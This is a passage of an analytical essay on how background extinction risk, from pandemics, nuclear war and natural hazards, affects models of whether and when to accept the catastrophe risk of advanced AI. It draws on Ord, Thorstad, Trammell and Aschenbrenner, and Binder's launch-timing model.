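Their argument supports spending on safety more clearly than it supports giving up AI. They note that very cautious regulation could deny people alive today new cures and longer lives, the same losses that lead Bostrom to such high cutoffs. A planner who counts only people alive today can therefore want a large safety budget and still prefer risky AI to no AI.

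## How much extinction risk remains without AI, and how does it limit the value of the future?

Caution about AI benefits future generations only if nothing else causes human extinction first. Jones's models leave out other risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, so in them humanity lasts for ever without AI. Including these risks shortens the future that an AI catastrophe would be expected to destroy. It also gives AI a possible benefit that Jones doesn't count, because a sufficiently capable system might reduce them.

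### Natural risks

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. Because this method doesn't require a list of hazards, the estimate also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered.

If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Our genus, *Homo*, is about 2 million years old, and the same one-in-ten test gives a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. The true rate is probably below this and could be much lower. A one-in-a-million test for *Homo* gives a more cautious upper limit of 1 in 140,000.

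One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can study its own history, so a long history might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this with several models of how long it takes a species to reach that stage. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. If extinctions were frequent, the few lucky species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have short histories. The bias is severe only if developing science always takes a long and nearly fixed time, which Snyder-Beattie's team considers implausible.

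The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since prehistory. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a natural disease that spreads further because people fly. The fossil record is no help in estimating the risk from nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

### Risks that people create

Toby Ord, who co-wrote that paper, estimated the risk from each source in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*. These estimates are Ord's judgements, and they have shaped much of the later debate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) used them to compare AI with other dangers.

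| Source | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI, for comparison | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural risks in total | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimates for sources other than AI add up to a little under 9% a century, or about 0.09% a year. More than a third of that comes from dangers nobody has identified yet. Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural risks add up to only about 0.003% a year, so nearly all of this background risk depends on technologies that are new or don't exist yet.

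Older estimates of overall risk are higher. A 2008 conference at Oxford produced a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by then. A modeller has to subtract the share that comes from AI before using these figures as background risk.

Superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, are much less worried about extinction than Ord. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Nuclear war accounted for 4 percentage points of this, AI for about 2 and pathogens for a little under 2. But the median superforecaster put the chance that pathogens would cause extinction, which the tournament defined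 as a population below 5,000, at only about 0.01%.

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone is about 300 times as high. Part of the difference is that Ord also includes catastrophes that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery, but most of it is probably disagreement about whether a pandemic could kill nearly everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, explains that this is hard because a catastrophe would have to kill almost all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

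*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the generalists, especially about AI. Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, though three years of results are weak evidence about how accurate forecasts will be over eighty years.

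Ord's estimates date from 2020 and the tournament's from 2022, so neither accounts for the AI systems people use now. This makes both estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics particularly uncertain.

### Who is responsible for a pandemic made with AI's help?

If somebody uses AI to design a deadly pathogen, the resulting pandemic could count as an AI risk or a background risk. McAleese treats engineered pandemics as a separate danger from AI. When comparing two futures, the useful test is whether the same danger would exist in the baseline.

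In an invented example, engineered pandemics carry an extinction risk of 0.02% a year without any AI, 0.03% with today's AI, and 0.05% with stronger AI. A planner deciding whether to allow stronger AI should include 0.03% in the baseline, because today's systems will remain in use either way. Only the extra 0.02 percentage points count against stronger AI. If the baseline were a world without any AI, the extra risk would be 0.03 percentage points.

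If a pandemic risk exists only because of stronger AI, treating it as background risk makes the baseline look too dangerous and AI too safe. The opposite mistake makes AI look too dangerous. A modeller could also count the same pandemic risk twice by combining Ord's 1 in 30 estimate with a survey estimate of AI risk, if survey respondents were thinking partly of AI-made pathogens.

Jones's δ is a one-time risk, taken at adoption, whereas an AI that makes pathogens easier to design adds a little risk every year. That yearly risk belongs in the hazard rate of the AI future. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks, if AI provides them, would lower the same rate.

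### How a constant hazard limits the future

If the chance of extinction is a constant h each year, the expected length of the future is the sum of the chances of surviving to each later year:

expected length = ∫ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h

At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If the only risks are the nuclear, environmental and natural ones that Ord estimates, about 0.003% a year in total, it can expect to last about 31,000 years. If the only risks are natural, at most 1 in 870,000 a year, it can expect to last at least 870,000 years.

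In a welfare calculation, as Houlden noted, such a hazard works like an extra h on the discount rate:

welfare = ∫ u(c) × e^(−(r + h)t) dt

Background extinction risk adds to the discount rate, so it matters most to planners who care most about the distant future. A hazard of 0.1% a year hardly affects a planner with Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, because it raises the rate only to 2.1%. For a planner with a rate of 0.1%, the same hazard doubles the rate to 0.2% and halves the value of a steady future.

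Background extinction risk also weakens Bostrom's claim in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If people faced a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, every ten years of delay would carry about a 1% chance of extinction, so the same cut would justify a delay of only about ten years.

### What is it worth to make one century safer?

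The philosopher David Thorstad derives a more surprising result in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of human life is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. A century counts only if people survive it, so the future is worth

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If extinction risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

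Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the value of everything after it. The gain is the product of the two:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whatever the risk r is, because r cancels. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries of human life, so the gain is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

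If people lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the gain is larger when the risk is low. One point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. Advocates of heavy spending to prevent extinction often stress how high the risk is, but Thorstad shows that this can undermine their case, because surviving this century is worth less if every future century is also dangerous.

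The result depends on the value of each century, v, staying the same. If each century is worth more than the one before, survival is worth more too. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under different assumptions about growth.

| Value of the Nth century from now | 20% risk a century | 2% risk a century | 0.2% risk a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (v) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
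| N times v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² times v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Faster growth makes the risk level matter more. The bottom row might describe a civilisation that keeps expanding into new territory. But in Jones's model with γ = 2, the value of a year of life can rise only from 6 to 7, no matter how rich people become. The rest of the growth would have to come from a larger population, and most demographers expect the population to shrink.

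Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom had calculated that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, if Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. Thorstad points out that this requires lowering the *cumulative* risk, the chance of extinction at any time in those billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century, which nobody alive today can ensure on behalf of millions of later generations.

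A second mistake is to leave out other extinction risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion reduced biological risk by 1% in every century. In one of their three models, it was between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad kept their inputs but added a total extinction risk of 20% a century. The cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000, because many of the lives saved from a pandemic would be lost to another catastrophe. If the spending lowered the risk only in the current century, the cost was between $60,000 and about $3 million. For comparison, good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

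The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming a very large population for a very long time, when the number of people may soon start falling. Even if people settle space quickly, preventing extinction may not be the better use of money. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people start spreading through the galaxy in 1,000 years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars on preventing extinction is then better than spending it on global health only if the later risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad finds that this limit falls to about 0.15% if each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers. Ord's background risk of almost 9% is far above both limits.

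Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else. These results don't show that safety spending is wasteful. Shulman and Thornley's calculation for living Americans, for example, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the distant future.

### Could the danger pass?

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was living in a "time of perils", when people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through it, the risk might fall to almost nothing, and the future would be very long.

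Thorstad includes this possibility in the model. The risk is 20% a century for N centuries, then drops to a lower level permanently. These are the values of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain from reducing extinction risk is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts one weekend and a long, happy life would follow, they should spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

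So far, Thorstad finds no good reason to expect such a drop. Sagan and Ord suggest that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk so sharply. Ord hopes for more unity between countries, for instance. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does now. It would have 20 times as many as a country with 5% of the world's people. Thorstad considers even a 20-fold increase in the reason to prevent extinction far too small for the argument.

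Another suggestion is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. It would offer less protection against an engineered pathogen, which could travel to Mars with the settlers, or against a hostile superintelligence. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

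Thorstad takes most seriously an argument that Aschenbrenner made in a 2020 paper. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises at first and then falls, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad has several objections:

- In the 2020 model, consumption creates the danger, but most people who worry about extinction blame new technology.
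- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.
- The model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. Real governments would often rather leave the cost to other countries or to later generations.

In the newer version, written with Trammell, more advanced technology raises the hazard directly, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower it. This answers the first objection. The third still applies to the hopeful result, because the hazard falls if governments choose good policies but might not if they choose bad ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that a long future requires the hazard to fall. If it stayed at 0.1% a year forever, extinction would eventually be certain. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero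 fast enough that its total over all future years is finite.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* offers a different reply, arguing that even a modest chance of getting the risk down to almost zero gives the future enormous expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%. The future is worth 4v in the first case and almost 10,000v in the second, so it is worth about 1,000v on average. The arithmetic is right, which means Thorstad's cap applies only to someone who is nearly sure that the risk will stay high. But nearly all the expected value comes from the second case, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

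For lack of space, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. For a planner choosing between a future with AI and one without, this argument matters most.

### Background risk in Jones's formula

The effect of background risk on the cutoff depends on whether AI leaves that risk unchanged or removes it. We can calculate this effect by adding a background hazard of 0.1% a year to Jones's singularity formula, with γ = 2 and no improvement in health. That hazard is close to Ord's total for sources other than AI.

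At the usual effective discount rate of 2%, the baseline is worth

7/0.021 − 1/0.041 = 333.3 − 24.4 = 308.9

If AI doesn't change the hazard, the AI future is worth 7/0.021, or 333.3, and the cutoff is 1 − 308.9/333.3, or 7.3%. If AI removes the hazard, the AI future is worth 7/0.02, or 350, and the cutoff is 11.7%. The table also gives new calculations for more patient planners.

| Effective discount rate before background risk | No background risk | AI leaves a 0.1% hazard alone | AI removes the 0.1% hazard |
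|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Jones) | 7.1% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 51% |

If AI doesn't change the hazard, the cutoff rises only a little. The hazard reduces the value of the distant future, which an AI catastrophe would destroy. It has much less effect on the value of the next few decades, when AI's wealth makes the most difference. Jones found that the cutoff falls to zero as the planner becomes perfectly patient. If the hazard is 0.1% both with and without AI, the cutoff falls only to 0.7%.

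If AI removes the hazard, patience has the opposite effect, because a planner who cares more about distant generations places more value on a chance of reaching them. With a constant baseline hazard, people without AI would die out after 1,000 years on average, and only successful AI could give them a longer future. The long-term case for caution, that even a small extinction risk is too much, assumes that humanity would have an enormous future without AI.

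MacAskill's estimate of 50 quadrillion future lives is an extreme case. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the expected number is only about 95 billion. If AI removed that risk and nothing else changed, the full 50 quadrillion would be possible again, and a planner who didn't discount the future would accept almost any risk short of certain extinction.

In the formula, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as adding 0.1 percentage points to the ordinary death rate. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the usual planner's cutoff is 30.4% without background risk. With a 0.1% yearly background risk, the cutoff is 29.4% if AI leaves that risk unchanged and 33.8% if AI removes it, so halving the death rate still matters far more to this planner than removing the background risk.

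### How much depends on the estimate

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ so much that a single value for background risk would be misleading. The next table shows the cutoffs for several levels of background risk, assuming AI removes it completely.

| Background hazard | Basis | Cutoff at 2% | Cutoff at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% a year | The natural limit, rounded | 7.1% | 0.8% |
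| 0.003% a year | Ord's nuclear, environmental and natural risks | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.01% a year | An invented middle value | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.1% a year | Ord's total without AI, rounded up | 11.7% | 51% |

The disagreement over extinction risk without AI matters little for Jones's usual planner, but it changes the answer more than sixtyfold for a very patient one. Most of the high estimate comes from engineered pandemics and unidentified dangers, which are also the hardest risks to estimate.

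The patient planner's 51% also depends on the assumption that successful AI is certain to remove the hazard. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence (one with goals that match people's) could eliminate all further risks. That claim follows largely from McAleese's definition of superintelligence, and nobody can test it yet. If the chance of removal is only 10%, the patient planner's cutoff is about 10%, compared with 1.3% if AI never removes the hazard. If AI instead doubles the hazard, for example by making pathogens easier to design, the patient planner should reject AI even if the launch itself is perfectly safe, and the usual planner's cutoff would drop to 2.9%.

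The patient planner accepts a 51% risk because the alternative is never having AI. But safe AI might arrive later. If it arrived in ten years and removed the hazard then, the cutoff would be only 1.1%. Nearly all of that is the 1% chance of extinction from other causes during the wait. For a 50-year delay, the cutoff would be 5.2%.

McAleese guesses that each year of safety research would lower AI risk by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, nuclear, environmental and natural risks add only about 0.003 points a year, roughly 300 times less, and all the non-AI risks together add about 0.09 points. McAleese still wouldn't delay AI for centuries, because safety research would eventually bring smaller gains while other dangerous inventions arrived. The comparison depends heavily on the one-point guess, which McAleese calls very uncertain.

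Finally, people might bring the danger under control without AI. If they face a 0.1% hazard for 100 years and none after that, the patient planner's cutoff is about 10%, compared with 51% if the hazard stays constant. Halting technology to avoid AI might keep the hazard constant, which would leave the cutoff at 51%. The usual planner's cutoff hardly changes, at 11.2% if the hazard ends after a century and 11.7% if it never does.

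## Is a world that halts technology safe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to baselines without background risk because a society that stops developing technology keeps the dangers it already has. Aschenbrenner introduced the argument in a 2019 forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and he and Trammell rewrote it for a 2024 paper, which they revised in December 2025. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The claim that stagnation is risky is easier to defend than the claim that growth leads to safety.

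### Old dangers keep adding up

Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation next year even if nobody invented anything new. This is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the weapons exist.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate, h, depend on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard, X, is the sum of h over all future years, and the chance that a catastrophe never happens is e^(−X). If technology stops for good, h stays at its current level and X grows without limit. If h is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% of surviving a thousand years and 0.7% of surviving five thousand.

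Returning to a safer time wouldn't keep the world safe forever either. The authors imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If the world kept returning to 1924, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

A catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress unless some level of technology brings the hazard down towards zero. If such a level exists, reaching it sooner helps.

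### Why faster progress can lower the total risk

The usual way to add up the hazard is year by year. The authors add it up by technology level instead:

X = ∫ h(A) × (1 / speed of progress at A) dA

Each level contributes its yearly hazard multiplied by the time people spend there. Doubling the speed halves the time, so it halves the contribution.

As an invented example, suppose people must pass through three stages of technology, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, before reaching a stage with no danger.

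| Path | Years in each stage | Cumulative hazard | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double speed | 25 | 12.5% | 88% |
| Normal speed | 50 | 25% | 78% |
| Half speed | 100 | 50% | 61% |
| Permanent halt in the first stage | No limit | No limit | 0% |

At double speed, people enter the dangerous second stage after 25 years instead of 50. People in year 40 would therefore face a hazard three times as high as at normal speed. They might well blame progress for it, even though the total danger is lower.

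A planner who discounts the future could prefer a permanent halt purely for safety, even though it makes extinction certain in the end. In the example, the halt is at least as safe as normal progress for the first 250 years, because it avoids the second stage. At Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, less than 1% of a steady future's value comes after that date.

A temporary pause can also lower the cumulative hazard if people catch up afterwards. Suppose they halt technology for ten years in the first stage, then get through the second in 40 years instead of 50. They add ten years at 0.1% a year and avoid ten at 0.3%, so the cumulative hazard falls by two percentage points. Gan's early pause works in much the same way.

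### Why the danger might fall as people get richer

The safe stage is still only an assumption. The authors admit that anyone who thinks technology has so far made the world more dangerous would be speeding up technology in "blind hope" that the trend reverses.

Their second model offers a reason for a reversal. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the share of it, x, that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

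h = constant × A^α × x^β

The hazard rises with technology and falls as people give up more consumption for safety. The authors assume that β is larger than α, so people could always reduce the danger by keeping consumption fixed and putting all further growth into safety.

While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. People value survival more as they get richer, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level, and 13 if consumption doubles. Eventually the planner starts to make sacrifices for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

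Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with growth of 2% a year and γ = 1.5, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose the other inputs so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. In this simulation, the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%.

In this simulation, suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to all technology would lower it by about 0.6 points. A century-long halt would lower it from 65% to 59%, and a thousand-year halt would lower it to 24%. The model therefore provides a strong argument against a permanent halt but only a weak one against a ten-year halt.

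Safety takes up more and more of the economy. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people's consumption grows by only 0.8%, so the share they consume halves about every 58 years.

The hopeful result requires γ above 1, which puts a ceiling on utility. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner spends more on safety, but the hazard falls too slowly for its total over time to stay finite, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and faster progress can shorten humanity's expected survival time because people reach that level sooner.

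Technology must also keep growing fast enough for survival to be possible. If it grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, then with the simulation's values survival is possible only if k is above 5. In the earlier invented research example, with a constant number of researchers, income eventually grows only with the square root of time, so k is 0.5. Living standards would keep rising forever, but in this model the hazard would fall too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. A constant or shrinking population could therefore be dangerous for the same reason as a halt, though it might take thousands of years to matter.

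### When each new step is dangerous

Much of the worry about AI concerns transition risk, the danger of developing or launching a new system. Moving faster doesn't necessarily reduce this risk, because people still have to develop and launch the same systems.

In the 2024 paper, ζ (zeta) measures how the yearly danger rises with the speed of development. Jones's models implicitly set ζ at 1. Doubling the speed then doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when researchers run them at the same time than one after another, and faster development raises the total danger. Faster development lowers the total danger if ζ is below 1.

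The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Slower growth reduces transition risk when ζ is above 1, but it also exposes people to state risk for longer, according to the explanation quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper. Stopping completely would be safest if all danger came from new steps, but as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is above zero.

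A simple version shows why. Let g be the speed of progress relative to today's, s the state risk people would face at today's speed on the way to safety, and k the transition risk at today's speed. With ζ = 2,

total risk = s/g + k × g

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at g = √(s/k). The table uses invented values of 10 percentage points for s and 2.5 for k.

| Speed relative to today | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative hazard |
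|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100% | 0.25% | 100.25% |
| Half | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
| Today's speed | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Double | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Four times | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

Up to double today's speed, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Beyond that, it makes them richer but less safe. But if the state risk were a hundred times smaller, at 0.1 points, the best speed would be a fifth of today's, so the best speed can be above zero and still call for a large slowdown.

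Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous. Once the planner in the 2024 model is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. When several dangerous experiments run at once, the planner has more reason to spend on safety, and the same spending protects against all of them. That shared protection is realistic for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory must buy for itself. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its formula overstates this advantage.

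### When progress outruns safety

The argument about state risk applies to speeding up technology as a whole, so that every invention that affects the danger arrives sooner by the same amount. It doesn't show that speeding up one dangerous technology is safe. The authors note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

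They also give an example in which faster progress makes a catastrophe certain. Technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures improve on their own schedule and reduce the danger in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The hazard at time t is the product of the two. Suppose it starts at 1% a decade, an invented figure, and t counts decades. The cumulative hazard is then 1%/(1 − k):

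- 2% if k is 0.5
- 10% if k is 0.9
- unlimited if k is 1 or more

The important assumption is that safety doesn't speed up with technology. This could describe AI quite well if more chips make systems more capable but can't replace the time needed for research on controlling them. A reader of Aschenbrenner's post raised two such arguments. Wei Dai had argued that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to split among many people, and that unsafe AI gains more from extra computing power. If either is right, slower growth gives safety researchers a better chance to keep up.

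The same reader thought a halt would remove most of the danger. Starting from Ord's estimate of a 19% chance of a human-made existential catastrophe this century, the reader removed the risks from AI and unforeseen inventions and reduced the risk from engineered pandemics. That left a risk of between 0.3% and 4%.

Trammell replied that the 19% comes mostly from things Ord expects to happen later in the century. He guessed that if the current hazard were 1% a century, stopping growth might cut it only to 0.8%, since most of the hazard would come from dangers such as existing nuclear weapons.

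But Trammell's reply doesn't make a halt look dangerous compared with continuing. At 0.8% a century, a halted world would take about 2,600 years to build up as much risk as Ord expects this century. A halt is worse only if continuing would lead to a very safe world after this century, or if a planner cares about what happens thousands of years from now.

### Shulman's objection

The claim that wealth leads to safety depends on someone weighing consumption against survival for the whole world. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post quotes Carl Shulman's objection that this assumes away nearly all of the problem.

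Shulman points out that a planner for the whole world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons and so would have no arsenals. Under such a planner, the world would also have learned enough from earlier coronaviruses, such as SARS, to stop Covid-19. Real governments do much less because even the largest country has only a small share of the world's people, so most of the benefit of its safety spending goes to others, and because politicians care more about what happens during their own terms. Fear of conquest can also drive countries to build dangerous weapons, however rich they are.

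One reply is that short-sightedness matters more than national rivalry. A US government that cared equally about everyone in the world might pay ten times as much to prevent extinction, and one that cared equally about all future generations might pay many thousands of times as much. But caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse, because it makes it matter more who controls that future.

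Shulman's objection weakens the second model most, in which the planner lowers the hazard. The first model has no planner, so a permanent halt is still eventually fatal if some state risk remains. Without good policy, though, there is much less reason to expect continued growth to reach a safe stage.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they call for research on how real policy goes wrong. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, because in their model growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM overlooks this when it recommends speed as the only way to reduce people's exposure to danger.

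### Is pausing AI like halting technology?

A pause on stronger AI would still let biologists develop vaccines and engineers build better pathogen detectors, but it would also let people invent other dangerous things. A general halt to technology would stop both the protective and the dangerous work. Pausing AI would come close to a general halt only if AI were going to produce nearly all technological progress, as some opponents of a pause expect.

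Safety research can also continue during an AI pause, whereas the hazard rate stays constant under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's permanent stagnation. In Gan's model, slowing down adds months of state risk, which comes from systems already in use. It doesn't change the transition risk from training stronger systems unless researchers learn something useful in the extra time. A pause removes the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues.

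How long the state risk remains a problem depends on safety research. In Gan's paper on agreements, a year of research at the usual level multiplies the hazard of every later system by about 0.36. If AI stayed frozen forever and research continued at that pace, the frozen system's total future risk would equal about one year of risk at its starting hazard. A system that starts with a hazard of 1% a year would add about 1% in total. If research achieved nothing, the hazard would stay at 1% a year, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

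The AI Futures Project's Plan A, an actual proposal, is closer to the first case. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. By Gan's formula, five years of safety research would cut the danger from the paused systems by more than 99%, or by about 92% if the research were half as productive as expected. These figures depend on the same untested judgments about safety research as Gan's other results.

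Research on controlling AI wouldn't reduce the danger of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. During a long AI pause, people would face those dangers without whatever help stronger AI could give.

### How long should people wait?

Binder's timing model, which Gan and Bostrom's later models resemble, compares the risk of waiting to launch superintelligence with the improvements in AI safety that waiting allows. It has only two outcomes, a long and flourishing future or extinction. Each year without superintelligence carries a background risk h of extinction. Launching it kills everyone with probability x. If the launch succeeds, the AI removes all other dangers.

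Suppose that safety research reduces x at a yearly rate λ (lambda). If people launch after t years, the chance of a good future is

W = e^(−ht) × (1 − x)

Waiting a little longer has two effects on W. Background risk reduces it in proportion to h × (1 − x), and safer AI raises it in proportion to λ × x. People should wait while the gain is larger, and launch when the two are equal:

λ × x = h × (1 − x), which gives x = h / (h + λ)

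With a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk falling by 10% a year, the answer is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. The table shows how the answer changes if background risk is ten times higher or lower.

| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 46 years | 62 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |
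| 1% | 9% | 1 year | 17 years |

The level of AI risk at which people should launch depends only on the ratio of the background risk to the rate at which AI risk falls. If AI risk fell by just 1% a year, people facing a background risk of 0.1% a year should launch when AI risk reaches 9%, the same level as in the bottom row.

Delaying the launch of AI raises the chance of a good future, even though background risk accumulates during the delay. If AI risk starts at 10% and background risk is 0.1% a year, launching today gives a 90% chance of a good future, and launching after 23 years gives about 97%. Never launching gives no chance, because in this model the background risk never ends. Launching any AI that might succeed is therefore better than a permanent halt, for the same reason that stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

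Binder's rule has the same form as the one implied by Bostrom's formula, which gave a threshold of 19% for the same rate of safety progress. Binder's threshold is only 1% because humanity is much less likely to go extinct from other causes in a given year than an individual is to die.

Governments may also apply the rule to their own survival. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch AI once the AI risk fell to 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. Better safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, and everyone would face the 8% risk.

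### AI compared with the other dangers

Binder's model holds background risk constant, but most of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from technologies that don't exist yet. McAleese separates state risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, from transition risks. McAleese thinks state risks are so small that people could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without much extra danger from them. The non-AI transition risks total about 8% this century, which McAleese compares with Ord's 10% for AI.

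A general halt would avoid most of that 8%, but a pause on AI alone would not. The strongest argument for building AI first is therefore that, if it goes well, it could help people handle the other dangerous inventions. If AI were long delayed, they might have to survive those inventions and then AI as well. But building AI first leaves less time to make it safe.

A rough calculation suggests that a long delay is easier to justify when AI risk starts high. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk today and would remove all other dangers if it went well. Launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting a century means first surviving the 8% risk from other dangers, so the wait is worthwhile only if safety research cuts AI risk to below about 2%. If AI risk starts at 50%, McAleese's guess for a superintelligence built in 2022, it has to fall only to about 45%.

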